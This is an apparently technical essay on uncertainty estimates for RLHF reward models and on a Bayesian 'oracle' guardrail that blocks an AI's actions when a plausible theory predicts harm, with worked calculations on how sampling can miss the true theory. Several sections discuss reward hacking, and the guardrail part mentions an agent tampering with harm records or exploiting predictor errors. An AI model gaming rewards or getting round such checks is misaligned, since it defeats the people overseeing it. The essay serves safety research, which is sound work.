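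The Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. Its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. This matrix grows with the square of the number of weights, so Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, calculate it only for the last layer, which has about 512 weights. Let dᵢ be the difference in features between the two answers in pair i, pᵢ the predicted probability of the observed preference, and λ the precision of a Gaussian prior. The Hessian and the variance of an answer's score are then

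$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top} + \lambda I, \qquad s^2 = h^{\top}H^{-1}h$$

Cercola and colleagues use the variance to choose which answers to show people next, not to bound risk. The last-layer version ignores uncertainty about the features, as Bayesian REX did when it sampled only the last layer of its Atari reward model. In 2024 Adam Yang and colleagues instead applied the Laplace approximation to adapter weights, which includes some of that uncertainty.

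Some networks output a mean and a variance for each answer. Training fits this variance to noise in the labels, such as disagreement between people, so it can be small even for an unfamiliar answer. A related model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) outputs a score and a confidence, which together define a Beta distribution for the probability that one answer beats another.

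The spread of that distribution depends heavily on κ, a training setting that controls the weight of the prior. Hong and colleagues prove that, with a uniform prior, the loss for a single pair is lowest when the two Beta parameters add up to 2 + N/κ, where N is the number of example preferences in the prompt. With one example, lowering κ from 1 to 0.1 reduces the standard deviation at this optimum from 0.24 to 0.08 without any new data. AVRIL's variance depended similarly on a setting.

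### How uncertainty changes the effective reward

The policy needs one number per answer to optimise, even if the reward model supplies a whole distribution p(r). Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic number and an optimistic one. The pessimistic version imagines an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of η times the KL divergence:

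$$r_{\text{low}} = \min_Q \left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\}$$

1. Setting the derivative to zero gives Q ∝ p(r)e^(−r/η), which moves probability towards low rewards.
2. Putting this Q back into the formula gives −η log E[e^(−r/η)], with the expectation taken over p.
3. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance s², the expectation is exp(−μ/η + s²/(2η²)), so

$$r_{\text{low}} = \mu - \frac{s^2}{2\eta}$$

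The optimistic version treats e^(r/η) as the probability that an answer is optimal and averages it over p. For a Gaussian this gives μ + s²/(2η), so uncertainty raises the reward, because the exponential gives extra weight to the possibility that an uncertain answer is very good. Developers need the pessimistic version to limit reward hacking.

The pessimistic formula includes three common rules for ensembles as special cases. It approaches the average score when η is large and the lowest score when η is small, and when the scores are Gaussian, it subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average.

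Here is an invented example with η = 0.5, where the adjustment is equal to the variance:

| Quantity | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| True standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Optimistic reward | 4.00 | 2.54 |
| Pessimistic reward | 2.00 | 2.46 |
| Pessimistic reward, stated variance a quarter of the true one | 2.75 | 2.49 |

With the correct variances, pessimism makes B the better choice, and the trained policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by e^((2.00 − 2.46)/0.5), or 0.40. If the variances are a quarter of their correct values, the factor is 1.68, and the policy moves towards A, the uncertain answer that the penalty was meant to discourage.

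The effect on a tail bound is worse. An estimate with a quarter of the true variance has half the true standard deviation, so its stated 5% lower bound is only 0.82 true standard deviations below the mean. The score falls below that bound 21% of the time, and below a stated 1% bound 12% of the time.

The pessimistic reward also cannot replace such a bound. Even with the correct variances, 16% of A's distribution and 42% of B's lie below their respective pessimistic rewards.

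Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, but they name two prerequisites for using the formula. The reward model must output a distribution over rewards, not a single Bradley-Terry score, and the variance of that distribution must be calibrated, meaning it tracks the model's actual uncertainty. They recommend recording how confident annotators were, because ordinary training treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference alike.

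Small ensembles are poorly calibrated. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%. If the scores are Gaussian, the estimate from five members will, by chance alone, be a quarter of the true variance or less for about 9% of answers, and the estimate from three members will be that low for 22%. A policy that optimises the penalised score will tend to find these answers, whose variance is underestimated.

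### Four methods compared on held-out preferences

*RewardUQ* (Yang, Stante and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty: 20 small heads on a shared backbone, eight adapters, 20 random dropout masks, and a last-layer Laplace approximation. The researchers trained reward models on three sets of 62,000 to 273,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs. The backbones had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but those used with adapters and dropout had at most 4 billion.

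The most detailed analysis covered two backbones, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The average gap between predicted and observed preference rates was below 0.1 for all four methods. A second measure, which counts only how far the observed rate falls outside the stated bounds, was below 0.01. Across all experiments, this second measure typically stayed below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the 20 heads on one 32-billion-parameter backbone.

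The Laplace approximation did best in most settings on a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones, but the 20 heads beat it on one training set. Model size and the choice of starting model affected the results most. Methods with a fixed backbone did much better when the backbone came from a model already tuned to predict preferences.

The low errors are weak evidence that the intervals have the right width. The bound measure sorts comparisons into bins and compares the average bound in each bin with the observed rate, so a model with perfectly calibrated predictions would have zero error even if its intervals had no width. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If the upper bounds in a bin average 0.80 and the observed rate is 0.75, the bin passes, even if the true probability is 0.95 for a tenth of its comparisons.

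The study's Laplace method shows that the bound measure can be low even when the intervals are much too narrow. To save computation, the researchers left the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) out of the Hessian. That factor is never more than a quarter, so wherever the data outweigh the prior, the stated variance is at most about a quarter of the Laplace variance. The researchers also drew the intervals only half a stated standard deviation either side of the score. Such an interval holds at most about 20% of the Laplace posterior (a calculation that is not in the paper), yet the bound measure was below 0.01. The variances may still be useful for choosing which answers to label, since that depends mainly on which variances are larger.

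### Uncertainty penalties during training

Ono and colleagues compared several defences against reward hacking. The table gives the percentage of post-training answers that a gold model preferred to reference answers. AdvPO penalises uncertainty estimated from the last layer, and SignCert-PO is the researchers' own method.

| Task and policy | No penalty | Three-model ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
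|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The ensemble penalty helped on both instruction-following runs but made all four summarisation runs worse. The ensemble's members were smaller than the single reward model, but this doesn't explain the worst result, since three full-size members scored only 5.9% with Pythia 1B. AdvPO's results were better but still mixed. Several figures come from a single run, and the researchers tuned every method by its gold-model win rate, which would be hard if people were the only judges.

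Duan, Rong and colleagues had more success with a variational reward model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026). GPT-4.1 preferred their trained policy to the model it started from in 50% of comparisons and the starting model in 22%, with ties in the rest. The correlation between an answer's length and its score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. However, the method also makes the reward depend on a few features, and Duan and colleagues credit this sparsity with suppressing spurious cues, so the experiment doesn't show how much the uncertainty itself contributed.

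### A certified radius and its Bayesian counterpart

SignCert-PO uses the reward model's last layer differently. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes an answer more likely if its score is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The difference from the average is the answer's advantage, A. Ono and colleagues calculate how far the head's weights would have to move to change the sign of A. If h̄ is the group's average feature vector, moving the weights by δ changes A by δ·(h − h̄), which can't exceed the product of the two lengths. The sign is therefore safe within the certified radius

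$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h-\bar h\rVert}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each answer's advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where Δ is the answer's radius. Fragile answers, which have a small radius, therefore get less weight, and a radius below ε reverses the sign of an answer's advantage.

The Bayesian counterpart uses the last-layer Laplace posterior. The advantage then has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation

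$$s_A = \sqrt{(h-\bar h)^{\top}H^{-1}(h-\bar h)}$$

and the probability that its sign is wrong is Φ(−|A|/s_A), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5 and a feature vector at distance 1 from the average. Both have a radius of 0.5. If the preference data leave a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first advantage and 1 for the second, the probability of a wrong sign is less than one in a million for the first and 31% for the second.

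The certified radius guarantees the sign only if a correct reward model would have the same features and a head within that radius of the trained one. SignCert-PO sets ε to a chosen quantile of the radii in each batch instead of estimating how far the trained head is from a correct one. At the 0.4 quantile, about 40% of answers therefore count as fragile, however good the reward model is. Letting the backbone change too can only shrink the radius, at least to first order, so the head-only version may overstate robustness.

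The Bayesian version gives a probability, but only if the prior, the Bradley-Terry model, the fixed features and the Gaussian shape are all correct. It also needs the original preference data, which users of someone else's reward model may not have. Neither guarantee limits the size of the reward model's errors, so neither gives a tail bound on a policy's return.

The good results with SignCert-PO only modestly support the radius itself. Weighting answers by the size of A alone raised the Pythia 1B win rate from 21.0% to 54.3%, compared with 60.0% for the full method. With a very weak KL penalty, SignCert-PO did not prevent the collapse in gold reward.

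### Checks that remain possible

An analyst can use held-out preferences to test the variance estimates as well as the predictions, by grouping pairs by predicted variance and checking calibration within each group, particularly the most uncertain one. Asking several people about the same pair helps separate disagreement between people from the model's epistemic uncertainty.

These checks need repeating on answers from the current policy, because training changes what the policy writes. In the summarisation task, Ono and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell towards 50%, or chance level. With SignCert-PO, accuracy stayed around 60%.

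In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found a bias in their reward model, which estimates the chance that a partly finished solution will lead to a correct answer. Its errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem but were much larger on a data set left out of training. When a weaker language model had to finish the solutions, the estimates were too high on average. Even with the correct variance, a mean that is too high would give an unsafe bound, so Qiao and colleagues give more weight to the ensemble members with lower predictions.

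MCMC is also practical if it samples only the last layer. With fixed features and a Gaussian prior, the posterior over the head's weights is log-concave, so it has only one mode for the chains to find. For 512 weights and 62,000 preference pairs, one evaluation of the likelihood takes about 32 million multiplications, a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. R-hat and tail ESS then apply again, and the draws can be compared with the Laplace approximation to check its 5% quantile. This comparison would have exposed the missing factor in the Hessian, but it can't detect errors in the backbone.

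None of the studies above tests how often a stated 5% bound fails. *RewardUQ* measures average calibration, while Ono and colleagues and Duan and colleagues mainly measure accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. Simulation-based calibration of the last layer would test the failure rate directly. Each simulated set of preferences counts as one trial, however many answers the tester checks, because all the scores from one head share its errors. If the stated variance were a quarter of the true variance, the expected excess of failures over 5% would reach three standard errors after about 18 trials.

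## A bound on the probability of harm that assumes an exact posterior

An AI system that knows what people want can still cause harm if it misunderstands how the world works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore consider a posterior over whole theories of the world, of which rewards are only one part. They propose a guardrail that checks each action before the system takes it. It finds the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit.

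The paper compares the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that expert is in the minority, but acting on the most serious warning is safe as long as that expert is on the committee. The true theory is very likely to be in the plausible set when the posterior is exact, but it can easily be missing when the set is built from samples.

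### Why the true theory keeps some probability

A theory assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, which may depend on each other and on the system's own actions. The theories form a list, finite or infinite, and theory i has prior probability P(i). The true theory, i\*, must be on the list with a prior above zero. Proposition 4.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

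$$P(i^* \mid Z_{1:t}) \;\geq\; \delta\, P(i^*) \quad \text{at every time } t$$

where Z₁:ₜ stands for the first t observations. The proof follows the inverse of the true theory's posterior, W = 1/P(i\* | Z₁:ₜ):

1. Let p(z) be the probability of the next observation z under the true theory, and m(z) its average probability under all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule, observing z multiplies W by m(z)/p(z).
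2. The true theory generates the data, so z occurs with probability p(z). In the expected value of m(z)/p(z), p(z) cancels. What remains is the sum of m(z) over the observations that can occur, which is at most 1. W therefore never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.
3. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. W starts at 1/P(i\*), so it reaches 1/(δP(i\*)) with probability at most δ.

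Similarly, a share whose price never rises on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price. This guarantee covers all times together, so checking repeatedly doesn't weaken it, although it does weaken the stopping rule for robots.

The limit is also nearly attainable. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.001 and assigns the first observation a probability of 0.05, while its only rival assigns it a probability of 1. If that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior falls to about 0.00005. The posterior stays there if both theories assign the same probabilities to all later observations.

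### The set of plausible theories

Let hᵢ be the probability of harm from the proposed action under theory i. Proposition 4.3 gives a weak bound, which also holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$h_{i^*} \;\leq\; \sup_i \frac{P(i \mid Z_{1:t})\, h_i}{\delta\, P(i^*)}$$

The bound follows from Proposition 4.2 because the true theory is one of the candidates and its term is at least as large as its harm probability. But the denominator is so small that the bound often exceeds 1, which makes it useless.

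For a stronger bound, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability, from i¹ downwards, and define the plausible set as

$$I^{\alpha} = \Big\{\, i^n : P(i^n \mid Z_{1:t}) \geq \alpha \sum_{m \leq n} P(i^m \mid Z_{1:t}) \Big\}$$

Equivalently, go down the ranking, keep a running total, and stop at the first theory that supplies less than a share α of the total so far. The total never exceeds 1, so the set includes every theory with a posterior of at least α. Proposition 4.4 follows: if α is below δP(i\*), the set contains the true theory at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Proposition 4.5 then bounds the true probability of harm by the highest one in the set:

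$$h_{i^*} \;\leq\; \max_{i \in I^{\alpha}} h_i$$

Here is an invented example with five theories, each with a prior of 0.2:

| Theory | Posterior | Share of running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 100% | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 33% | 0.02 |
| C | 0.06 | 6.3% | 0.05 |
| D | 0.03 | 3.0% | 0.90 |
| E | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.02 |

With α = 0.05, the set contains A, B and C, and the bound is 0.05 with about 75% confidence. Lowering α to 0.02 adds D and raises the bound to 0.90, with about 90% confidence. At that confidence, the weak bound would be 1.35. The posterior average is only 0.04.

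Choosing α requires a lower limit on the true theory's prior, which someone has to assume because nobody knows which theory is true.

Using the worst case has an advantage when the data can't separate two theories. Bengio and colleagues describe one theory that predicts actual harm and another that predicts only recorded harm. Both fit the data equally well until the recording fails or someone tampers with it. A small enough α very probably keeps both theories in the set, so a system could avoid even a first act of tampering if the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

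### How many draws it takes to find a rare theory

The propositions assume that the guardrail can examine every theory in the set. The calculations below, which are not in the paper, show what happens if it can examine only the theories a sampler has drawn.

With a prior of 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the true theory's posterior may fall to 0.00005. The probability that n independent draws all miss it is 0.99995ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires

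$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99995} \approx 60{,}000$$

That many effective draws would take about 170 days at PolicyWalk's speed in the 144-state grid world. A chain stuck in another mode might never sample the theory.

But once a sampler has found the theory, the worst-case bound doesn't depend on how often the theory appears. The guardrail can calculate each theory's prior times its likelihood, and the unknown P(D) cancels in the definition of the set. If the sampler has missed other theories, the running total is too low, which can only let more of the found theories into the set. The bound therefore still holds if the true theory is among those found. In the earlier two-mode example, a single draw from the high-regret mode would be enough to reveal the worst case, but a VaR bound also depends on how much weight the samples give that mode, so it can be too low even after a chain has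 found it.

Weighting each theory by how often it is drawn would lose this advantage. In 60,000 draws, the true theory appears three times on average, and it must appear about three times to reach a share of 0.00005. It would fail to reach that share 42% of the time.

Drawing from the posterior is also an inefficient way to search for the theory. About 3,000 draws from the prior would include it with 95% probability. Tempering also produces draws from flattened distributions, which a VaR calculation has to discard but the search could use.

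The search can be faster still if the sampler favours theories that predict harm. Suppose the true theory gives an action a 0.9 probability of harm and all the others give it 0.0001. If the sampler draws theories in proportion to posterior times harm probability, the true theory's share of the draws rises from 0.00005 to 0.31, and nine independent draws are enough. But a chain would still have to reach the true theory's mode, and each new action would need its own search.

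Blind search is still impractical for complex theories. If the prior halves with each bit needed to write a theory down, a 100-bit theory has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and finding it by drawing from the prior would take about 4 × 10³⁰ attempts. When reward functions have continuous weights, each exact reward function has probability zero, so the propositions would apply only after someone divided the weights into a grid, as PolicyWalk does with rewards.

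### Experiments with an exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten known features, each present or absent, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. There are only 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first, so they could calculate the posterior exactly. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a limit, which puts the agent's reward in conflict with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

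The experiment compared the worst-case guardrail with one that averaged the harm probability over the posterior and one that was given the true theory. When α was close to 1, the worst-case guardrail rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little reward. At values in between, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. A lenient limit can be unsafe even when the harm estimate is correct. If the guardrail allows a 10% risk at every step, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps can reach 93%.

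A separate test without blocking or explosions measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, so it is weak evidence that the bound holds for the actions a guardrail most needs to block.

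The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, almost the same as in the calculation above, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. Checking all 1,024 lists is easy, but finding the true one by posterior sampling could take about 60,000 draws. The experiment therefore tests the bound but not the inference that a larger problem would need.

### Samplers trained to visit every mode

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They write that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior, and ask how to correct for a learned predictor's errors, including errors an agent might exploit. As a possible solution, they suggest amortised inference, which trains a neural network in advance to produce posterior draws quickly. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio adds that such estimators can converge to the exact posterior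 as computing power increases, but that doesn't settle how much computing power is enough. A sampler could give every event a probability within 0.00005 of the exact value and still never produce the true theory.

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) is a type of amortised sampler that builds an object step by step. It learns to produce each object with probability proportional to a score, which for a theory would be its prior times its likelihood. Its draws are independent, so there is no chain to get stuck, but it can miss modes during training. *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (2025) describes how this happens in a related type of sampler, where a network that trains on its own output reinforces the modes it has already reached.

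Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers*, add a second network, the teacher, which looks for objects on which the first network has a large error. They tested it on grids where low-scoring cells surround the highest-scoring ones:

| Cells in the grid | Highest-scoring cells | Found by ordinary training | Found with a teacher | Scores calculated in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
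| 16,383 | 676 | 645 | 676 | 96,000 |
| 65,535 | 2,601 | 734 | 2,453 | 96,000 |
| 64,125 | 81 | 7 | 51 | 96,000 |
| 1,042,685 | 1,296 | 17 | 247 | 384,000 |

In the largest grid, the sampler found 15 times as many of the best cells with the teacher as without it, but it still missed 81% of them. The measured distance between the sampler and its target was almost the same in both cases. In the other three grids, scoring every cell once would have found all the best cells with less computation. Kim and colleagues warn that the teacher may itself miss modes in much larger spaces.

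In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) train the second network to avoid whatever the first already produces often enough. In a search among about 10¹³ short protein fragments, their method found roughly ten times as many promising candidates as competing methods. But such tests measure how well a method finds high-scoring objects, and a true theory with a posterior of 0.00005 may score low compared with its rivals.

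A low training error doesn't rule out a missed theory either. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) proves that the training error limits the sampling error, but the limit is "valid but vacuous" unless the training examples cover the places where the network is wrong. Even with good coverage, the limit would have to be extremely tight. It applies to the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and a sum of only 0.00035 would allow the sampler to give the true theory a thousandth of its correct probability.

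Tempering remains a strong alternative. *No Trick, No Treat* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025) found severe mode collapse in its own neural sampler and recommended parallel tempering combined with a generative model as a baseline. *Progressive Tempering Sampler with Diffusion* (2025) reports a combined method that evaluated the target far less often than other neural samplers, but took longer to run than parallel tempering alone. According to *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026), training a network on a series of targets, each less flattened than the last, prevents mode collapse if the steps between them are small enough. It is hard to verify that they are small enough when the number of modes is unknown.

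*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) compared a GFlowNet, which is an amortised sampler, with exact inference. The GFlowNet used about 1% of the computation, and its results looked nearly identical. But on one measure of distance, its average result was within the range expected from sampling noise in only 8% of cases. Small errors of this kind have little effect on an average, but they could remove a rare theory from a worst-case bound.

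### From the worst case to an average

The guardrail is part of a larger plan, proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), to build a system called Scientist AI that would estimate the probability of harm without having goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this plan but uses the posterior average instead of the worst case. Missing a theory with a posterior of 0.00005 changes that average by at most 0.00005. The average is therefore much easier to approximate, but gives little protection if that theory is true.

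The 2026 paper handles approximation errors with safety margins and by withholding uncertain answers. Its accuracy claims hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and it leaves corrections for finite data and computation out of scope. Its safety theorem concerns predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The theorem doesn't cover errors that come only from insufficient computation, such as missing a mode.

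The research page of LawZero, the organisation where Bengio and several co-authors work, listed no test of the 2024 bound with an approximate posterior as of November 2026. Researchers could start with the slot machine, replacing the exact posterior with a sampler's draws and counting how often the highest harm probability among the theories found was below the true probability. With only 1,024 theories, they could also tell whether each failure came from the sampler or would have happened with the exact posterior.
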